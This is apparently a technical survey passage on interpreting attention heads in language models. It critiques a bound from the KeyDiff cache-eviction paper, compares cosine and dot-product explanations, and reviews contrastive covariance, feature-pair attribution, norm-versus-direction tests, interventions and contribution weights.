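Here M is an upper bound on the squared norm of the keys, assuming the query has norm 1 and the head does not divide by √d. Applying the lemma to a real head means multiplying each key by the query's norm and dividing it by √d. With query and key norms of 15 and d = 128, the rescaled keys have norm 19.9, and M is about 396. For a key with 99% of the attention, the lemma then guarantees only that the cosine is at least −0.994, which allows the key to point almost directly away from the query. The lemma would guarantee a nonnegative cosine only if all the other keys together received less than e⁻⁷⁹² of the attention.

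The version for a finite number of keys, from which the paper derives the lemma, is also false as stated. A counterexample has a query of norm 1, 100 keys of norm 9.9 and one key of norm 0.1, with every key pointing directly away from the query. The short key scores −0.1 and the others −9.9, so the short key receives 99.4% of the attention with a cosine of −1. With M = 100, the paper's formula requires a cosine of at least −0.97. The proof replaces the key's length with its upper limit, which is valid only if the cosine is positive. It therefore does not cover the case in which a short key receives most of the attention because all the other keys point away from the query.

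A correct bound is easy to derive. If no norm exceeds 15, R² is at most 19.9 and every score is at least −19.9. For one key to receive 99% of the attention among 8,192 others, its score must exceed the lowest possible score by at least

ln(8,192 × 0.99 / 0.01) = 13.6

This requires a score of only −6.3 or more, which does not determine the sign of the cosine. With norms of at most 10, the same reasoning would require a cosine of at least 0.54. At the norms of 15 to 20 reported for current models, high attention alone does not imply alignment; one also needs to know how the other keys score.

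The second step holds up better. If the average key has a cosine of α with the query, and the chosen key has a cosine of β, Theorem 3.2 amounts to

cosine of the chosen key with the average key ≤ 1 − (β − α)² / 2

With α = −0.7 and β = 0.5, this is 0.28. Most keys have a high cosine with their average, so KeyDiff would tend to keep this one.

The theorem gives a reason to expect well-matched keys to be distinctive, but the converse does not follow. With the same α, a key at right angles to the average key can have any cosine with the query between −0.71 and 0.71. For Llama 3.2 3B, the paper has some direct evidence that distinctive keys are well matched, because the keys furthest in angle from the average key point towards the average query. It also notes that selecting the most distinctive keys largely recovers the attention sinks, so this evidence may apply more to sinks than to other tokens.

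### The same model in other coordinates

Yao and colleagues dispute an explanation of KeyDiff's performance that rests on cosines between keys, but not the performance itself. They point out that rewriting a model's weights without changing what the model computes could change which tokens KeyDiff drops, even with RoPE.

Suppose d = 4 and the average key is (1, 0, 1, 0). The table gives the cosine between this average and each of two keys, A = (1, 0, 3, 0) and B = (3, 0, 1, 0). Each rewrite doubles one pair of coordinates in all keys and halves the same pair in all queries.

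| Rewrite | Cosine of A | Cosine of B | KeyDiff drops first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.89 | Either |
| First pair doubled in the keys | 0.87 | 0.96 | B |
| Second pair doubled in the keys | 0.96 | 0.87 | A |

All three versions compute the same thing while the cache is complete. After one key has gone, their outputs can differ.

This is possible, but Yao and colleagues do not report how many tokens would change in a real model or how much accuracy would vary.

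Norm-based eviction has the same weakness, but ranking keys by their dot product with the average query does not. *Q-Filters* uses a similar measure, with the main direction of the queries in place of their average.

### Predicting attention and explaining it

In Llama 3.2 3B, the rank correlation between a key's dissimilarity to other keys and the attention it receives averages 0.94 and is at least 0.89 in every layer listed, which is impressive for a measure that uses no queries. However, rank correlation counts every token equally, and most tokens in a long text receive very little attention. The correlation can therefore be high mainly because the measure ranks those tokens well, even if it misplaces some of the few that receive much more attention.

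Because KeyDiff ranks keys before later queries arrive, it can predict only what those queries have in common. In a head where the average key and the average query point in opposite directions, a key that differs from the average key will often lie closer to the average query. Queries in general then attend to it more, which is the key preference described earlier. This may be why the rule works in Llama models, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason, because KeyDiff also does well with Qwen3 8B on a public leaderboard the paper cites. In the Qwen3 8B heads measured earlier, the average queries and keys are nearly perpendicular.

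KeyDiff did worse with the dot product than with the cosine, which is another difficulty for this account. If KeyDiff worked by estimating average attention scores, including each key's length should improve the estimate, as it does in *Q-Filters*. Either the average key is a poor substitute for the average query, or the keys with the highest average attention are not always the most useful to keep. Attention and usefulness can differ, as with sinks, which receive heavy attention although their values contribute almost nothing.

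Keeping sinks doesn't fully explain KeyDiff's success either. The paper also tests a method that keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. With 2,048 keys, Llama 3.1 8B scores 33.8 with this method and 45.1 with KeyDiff.

Much of KeyDiff's lead over the attention-based methods comes from processing the input in blocks of 128 tokens, which means those methods must score a key before the queries that will attend to it are available. In the paper's repeat of the test, which processes the whole input at once and omits one task, TOVA and SnapKV both score about 48.2 with 2,048 keys, and KeyDiff scores 47.8. Cosine similarity is a useful guide when later queries are missing, but it has no advantage over attention weights once they are available.

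KeyDiff ranks keys without using queries, and it does poorly when Llama 3.2 3B has to find one person's number in a long phone book with room for about 6,000 keys in the cache. At the fifth of ten list lengths, the model is right every time with a full cache and 40% of the time with KeyDiff. At the seventh and eighth, it is right 60% of the time with a full cache and never with KeyDiff. These figures are rough because there are only five phone books per length. TOVA does no better, because it too must discard most entries before the name to look up is known.

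The name in the question determines which entry matters, and the cosine between two keys contains no information about that name. To explain why a head attended to one entry more than another, a researcher has to compare the query for that name with both keys, taking the keys' lengths into account.

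## From a similarity score to evidence about routing

Suppose the final query in the phone-book test has a high cosine with the key of one entry. They might match on the name, on the entry's place in the list, or on something all the entries share. Even a match on the name may have had little influence on the attention weight, because other keys can match equally well or have larger norms. The head may also have attended to the entry without affecting the model's answer. To explain the answer, a researcher needs evidence on each of these points.

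### A cosine with other evidence behind it

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity as one of several pieces of evidence about a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They computed the head's queries for country names and its keys for city names, then centred both. A country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average cosine of +0.17, so the head's weights turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

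They then wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and place them all in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to each of the other four. Unlike the cosines, this result includes the effect of any preference for certain keys that all the queries share, which centring the queries removes.

The same head was harder to interpret in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the token "Ivory" from "Ivory Coast" gave 87% of its attention to the word "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia-related information into the residual stream at "a". Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia cut the attention to 8%, which fits the idea that the head avoids matching countries. But with the other 51 African countries, the median attention was only 27%, so something more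 specific to Ivory Coast must explain much of the 87%. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what this head does.

Comparing the directions an earlier head writes to with those a later head reads from can help find which earlier head might have supplied such information. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) makes this comparison while ignoring the size of the weights. In GPT-2 small, its measure identified known connections more clearly than one that keeps the weights' scale.

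### Contrastive covariances

Lee and colleagues isolate one property at a time by comparing queries with two sets of keys that differ in that property and, as far as possible, in nothing else:

1. Choose a property, such as a word's category. Collect pairs in which the query and key match on it and pairs in which they don't.
2. For every pair, multiply each coordinate of the query by each coordinate of the key. This gives a d × d matrix, q kᵀ.
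3. Average the matrices over the matching pairs to get C⁺ and over the non-matching pairs to get C⁻.
4. Subtract one from the other: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. Whatever affects both sets equally cancels.
5. Apply the singular value decomposition to ΔC. It gives pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, each with a strength. Keep the strongest pairs until they hold 99% of the total squared strength.

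The number of pairs kept is an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses for the property. The directions show where in the query and the key the property lies.

For example, suppose that d = 2 and that every vector's first coordinate is 1 or −1 depending on the category, while its second is 1 or −1 depending on something unrelated. The product of the first coordinates is then 1 in matching pairs and −1 in non-matching pairs. All the other products average zero, so ΔC has a 2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The decomposition returns one pair of directions, along the first coordinate.

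The diagonal entries of ΔC add up to the average dot product of matching query-key pairs minus that of non-matching pairs, which is 2 here. Changing the head's coordinates doesn't change this sum. Each pair of directions contributes its strength times the cosine between the two directions, so even a strong pair adds nothing to this difference if its directions are at right angles. It helps to check the alignment of each pair of directions before treating it as a reason for attention.

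Lee and colleagues do not centre the vectors or scale them to length 1, so longer queries and keys count for more, as they do in the attention head. A few very long keys could also dominate the averages.

They first tested the method on small heads trained to pick one item out of 16 by two hidden properties, each encoded in several dimensions. It recovered the right number of dimensions for both properties when the head had enough dimensions to encode them separately. They then swapped the parts of the correct item's key and another item's key that lay in the recovered directions. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention to the other item, while swapping the parts in randomly chosen directions moved much less. When the two properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head encoded them in overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the right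 numbers.

The researchers studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Using 2,000 prompts, they chose the three heads that most favoured the requested items. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, produced a single pair of directions. This is probably due in part to the design, because all the queries in one category's data ask for the same category, and a nearly constant query gives a matrix with one dominant pair whatever the keys are. The intervention gives better evidence. Exchanging the key components along the five recovered directions moved attention to an item from another category, far more effectively than exchanging those along five random directions. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads also use something else.

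A second experiment is closer to the phone book example. It used 3,000 prompts, each with a description of nine objects in lettered boxes and a question about which box held one of them. A head can find the right box by the object's name or by its position in the order. To isolate order, Lee and colleagues shuffled the same objects, always asked about the same one, and compared the correct box's key with the keys of boxes in other positions. To isolate the name, they compared the correct box's key with the same box's key in a copy of the prompt that named a different object.

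Representing order usually took two or three directions, and representing the name took nine or ten. Exchanging either part between the correct box and another moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random directions had a negligible effect. The order test used objects that had not been queried when the researchers computed the directions, so the result does not depend on one particular word.

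The directions can also be used to split each attention score. Projecting the query onto the order directions and then onto the name directions gives one part of the score for each set, plus a remainder. In one example, the name part contributed more than the order part, though there were also more name directions. The order part favoured a wrong box, an error that the final attention weights can hide. If the two sets of directions overlap, the result depends on which set is used first, and it can also change when the head is rewritten in other coordinates.

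The main limitation is that the researcher must know which property to look for. If a head matches on a property nobody thought to vary, the effect of that property stays in the remainder.

### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Another group of methods starts from a list of candidate features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called features. Each feature has an activation, a number that measures how strongly it is present. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the attention score in these terms:

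score ≈ sum over all pairs of zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ + bias terms

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i in the query's token, zⱼ is the activation of feature j in the key's token, and sᵢⱼ is the score the pair would add if both activations were 1. The weights determine sᵢⱼ, and the text determines the activations. A pair with sᵢⱼ = 0.2 and activations of 5 and 6 adds 0.2 × 5 × 6 = 6 to the score, while a pair with sᵢⱼ = 1 and both activations equal to 1 adds only 1.

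Kamath and colleagues used this kind of split to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to "Sally" after "Aunt". The heads responsible attended both to names in general and to the names of aunts or uncles. When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text broke off after "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and an aunt-or-uncle feature in the query matched one in the key. A cosine would have combined these two matches into one number.

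The terms add up to the score only if they include the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which can hide part of the explanation. Explaining one example also doesn't establish a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. The feature pairs suggested that the head would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, it did so strongly only for years up to 1986.

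A version that takes less compute uses only the weights, without running the model. Google has released sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, so anyone can compute sᵢⱼ this way for all the feature pairs in a head. In such tables for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, one head's strongest entries often pair a feature with itself, such as legal terms with legal terms. The tables leave out activations, and the simplest version also leaves out RoPE.

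*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Wynrow and Sharkey, 2024) explains why such tables can mislead. A pair of features may have a large sᵢⱼ but tiny activations in real text, or the two may never occur together. The model could even place features that never occur together close to each other to save space, since their match would do no harm.

Their own method learns separate features for queries and keys in GPT-2 small. It trains them to reproduce the attention weights rather than the vectors, because most variation in scores concerns keys that receive almost no attention. A second round of training multiplies sᵢⱼ by the activations and removes feature pairs that aren't needed to reproduce the weights. This left between 25,000 and 51,000 pairs per layer, out of about 69 million. Most of the reduction came from features that were never active, but the method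 also removed 80% to 90% of the pairs among active features. Many of the remaining pairs were hard to interpret.

The most recent approach in this group splits the weights themselves into components. In one attention layer, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found 15 active components in the query weights and 48 in the key weights. One query component responds to forms of "to be", and one key component to the word "it".

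| Method | What it needs | What happens to magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariances | Pairs that differ in a chosen property | Keeps it |
| Feature-pair attribution | A trained sparse autoencoder | Keeps it in the activations |
| Feature tables from weights | A trained sparse autoencoder | Leaves out how active each feature is |
| Bilinear dictionaries | Training on attention weights | Leaves it out of the first table, then restores it through the activations |

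### Plotting queries and keys together

Plots can suggest what a head matches on before anyone has a property to test. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots a head's queries and keys from many texts together in two or three dimensions. The goal is for query–key pairs with large dot products to appear close together, which requires two adjustments.

First, they shift all the keys so that the average key matches the average query. This doesn't change the attention weights, because the same vector is added to every key. Second, they multiply all queries by a number c and divide all keys by it, which leaves every dot product unchanged. They added this step because many heads in GPT-2 had short queries and long keys, or the reverse. On average, the query norm in GPT-2 was 4.59 below the key norm, while in BERT, another early language model, the two differed by only 0.41. Without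 rescaling, the queries can form a tiny cluster inside a loose cloud of keys, and distances in the plot are then a poor guide to attention.

Rescaling changes the cosines only when combined with the shift, because c determines how large the shift is compared with the differences between keys. Yeh and colleagues choose the c that makes distance track the dot product most closely, giving more weight to nearby pairs.

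In one BERT head, the rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product was −0.983. The average over heads was −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2. Some of this agreement is automatic, so these figures are weaker support for using cosine in place of the dot product than they appear. The cosine and the dot product of two vectors always have the same sign. For independent random vectors with 64 coordinates, the head dimension of these models, the correlation between cosine distance and dot product is already about −0.99. The correlation also weights every pair equally, while attention depends mainly on the few keys with the highest scores.

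The plots also add distortion. A researcher interviewed by Yeh and colleagues questioned how far to trust the shapes produced by t-SNE and the similar method UMAP. The plots are most useful for finding patterns to test by other means.

### Whether the match decided the weight

A match can account for most of a key's score without explaining why that key received the most attention. Removing the match from all the keys and recomputing the attention weights tests whether it does. A match that adds the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) therefore decomposes the difference between the attended key's score and the scores of the other keys.

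A claim based on cosine needs one more check, because key length might have decided the outcome. The identity q · k = ‖q‖ × ‖k‖ × cos θ suggests a test for a single query:

1. Record the norms of the keys, their cosines with the query and the true attention weights.
2. Set every key norm to the average, keep the cosines and recompute the weights.
3. Restore the norms, shuffle the directions among the keys and recompute the weights. Repeat this with many shuffles.
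4. Each time, note whether the top key has changed and how much attention has moved.

The amount of attention moved is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new weights, which is called the total variation distance. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this distance to check an approximation of the keys in a model's first layer. The approximation typically moved 5% of the attention.

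The table applies step 2 to the four keys from the earlier example and to a second query. Both queries have norm 15, the average key norm is 15, and d = 128.

| Key | Norm | Cosine with query 1 | Attention | With equal norms | Cosine with query 2 | Attention | With equal norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 21% | 88% | 0.40 | 93% | 99.7% |
| B | 20 | 0.20 | 79% | 12% | 0.10 | 7% | 0.3% |
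| C | 10 | −0.10 | <0.2% | <0.2% | −0.10 | <0.2% | <0.2% |
| D | 20 | −0.08 | <0.2% | <0.2% | −0.20 | <0.2% | <0.2% |

For query 1, giving the keys equal norms moves 67% of the attention and puts A on top instead of B. Across the 24 ways to assign the four directions to the four keys, an average of 59% of the attention moves, and B stays on top in 10. Direction rules out C and D, but length decides between A and B, so a high cosine would be the wrong explanation for why B gets the most attention.

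For query 2, direction explains why A gets the most attention. Making the norms equal moves only 6% of the attention and leaves A on top. The shuffles move 74% on average and leave A on top in 6 of 24 cases, the rate expected by chance if length played no part.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is most sensitive to new weights that are low where the true weights are high. With equal norms, it is 1.18 for query 1 and 0.16 for query 2. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this measure for a similar comparison. It injects a concept into a model's internal state and splits the resulting change in attention scores into a part due to the keys and a part due to the query. Over the full context, removing the key part changed the attention weights 3.1 to 7.1 times as much as removing the query part.

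Attention sinks can distort the test because giving a short sink key the average norm can raise its share to almost 100%, as an earlier example showed. That key would dominate the result, so it's best to run the test once with all the keys and once with the first key unchanged. Shuffling directions recorded after RoPE also mixes up the effects of position. If the claim is about content, the shuffle should exchange directions only between keys at similar distances from the query.

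The split between length and direction depends on the coordinates, so the test also has to be repeated in other allowed coordinates. Take a query (2, 1) and two keys, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). A receives 67% of the attention. The keys have equal norms, so step 2 changes nothing, while swapping their directions reverses the result, so direction seems to explain the whole difference in these coordinates.

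Doubling the first coordinate of the keys and halving that of the query changes the query to (1, 1) and A to (2, 0), but leaves B and the attention weights the same. Both cosines are now 0.71. Giving the keys equal norms results in 50% attention for each, while swapping their directions has no effect, so length seems to explain everything. The same can happen with RoPE if each coordinate in the example stands for a pair of coordinates. If modest rescaling changes the conclusion, the researcher can still explain the choice of key by the scores, but not by direction or length alone.

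### Changing queries and keys

Recomputing the weights shows what determined the attention, but not whether the attention affected the answer. To test that, a researcher has to change the attention while the model runs and see what the model produces.

Replacing a word in the text is the simplest intervention, but it changes the word's value vector and all later computation as well as its key. Editing only the key or only the query isolates routing. Lee and colleagues do this by exchanging parts between keys, and each part keeps a realistic size because it comes from a real key. They report where the attention went, so their results support claims about routing more directly than claims about answers.

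Kamath and colleagues traced the effect to the model's output. They selected the heads that carried information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt" and, only in those heads, removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key of "Sally". The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

They had to edit between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head compensates by starting to attend to it. When they froze the attention weights of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits. A head may therefore contribute to the answer in the unedited model even if editing that head alone has no effect.

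In another test, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of certain heads. Heads that respond to a true match reduced their attention to "banana", heads that respond to a mismatch increased theirs, and the answer changed from yes to no. Such a result is most convincing when compared with the effect of a same-sized edit in a random direction, which shows how easily any disturbance changes the answer.

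The equal-norm and shuffling test can also check whether the model's answer changes when it runs with the recomputed attention weights.

### What the value vectors add

A token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little, because the head adds up value vectors, and these differ in length and direction. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure a token's share of the output as

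contribution = attention weight × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(v, o)

where v is the token's value vector after the output matrix and o is the output. The contributions add up to 1, but a single one can be negative if the value vector points against the output.

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | (−0.2, 0) | −30% |
| Second | 20% | (2, 1) | 87% |
| Third | 10% | (2, −2) | 43% |

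In this made-up example, the output is (0.46, 0). The first token gets most of the attention but slightly reduces the output, which comes from the other two tokens. A high query–key cosine for the first token could explain why the head attended to it, but would not show what the head passed on.

Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ranked tokens by contribution or by attention weight, removed some of them by setting their value vectors to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the tokens with the highest contributions did more damage than removing those with the most attention, and removing the tokens with the lowest contributions did less damage than removing those with the least attention. This held for every model and removal rate. In the main comparison, they left attention sinks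 in place because removing them does disproportionate damage under the attention-based rankings.

Most of the improvement came from including direction. For tokens after the first in Llama 3.1 8B, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution. Multiplying it by the length of the value vector raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. Since all three factors are part of the definition of contribution, these percentages show which factors vary most. The evidence that the factors affect the model comes from the removal test.

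For the first token, attention weight explained only 8% of the variance. Its value vector is short but tends to point away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. Shrinking this vector towards zero steadily worsened the model's predictions, so even a very short value vector has some effect.

Contribution weights describe a layer's output, which later layers may not use or may reverse. Kamath and colleagues go further and calculate how much each head carries from a particular feature in one token to a particular feature in another, by multiplying the attention weight by the feature activations and the strength of the connection through the value and output matrices. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) makes a similar link using the model's weights. In its account, information passes when the query and key activate a matching pair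 of directions and the attended token also activates a direction that the value path transmits. Both methods connect the reason for attending with the information carried, but showing that the answer depended on that information still requires an intervention.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This query and key are unusually well aligned | Their cosine at the point where the head takes the dot product, compared with unrelated pairs from the same head |
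| They match on a particular property | A comparison that varies only this property, and an exchange of the matching parts with a random-direction control |
| The match decided where the head attended | The match's effect on the score differences between keys, and the weights recomputed without it |
| Direction, not length, decided it | Both the equal-norm and the shuffling test, with the same verdict in other allowed coordinates |
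| The token shaped the layer's output | Its contribution weight |
| Attending to the token changed the model's answer | An edit to the query, key or attention weight that changes the answer, with a control edit of similar size |
| Heads generally work this way | The same result in several models and training runs |

A paper that uses query–key cosines as evidence should report:

- the model, layers and heads, and how the researchers chose them
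- whether they recorded the vectors before or after normalisation and RoPE
- the number of texts and the distances between the tokens
- the mean and spread of the cosine for unrelated pairs
- typical query and key norms, along with the attention scores and weights
- how much the result changes in other allowed coordinates
- the size of any intervention and the result of its control
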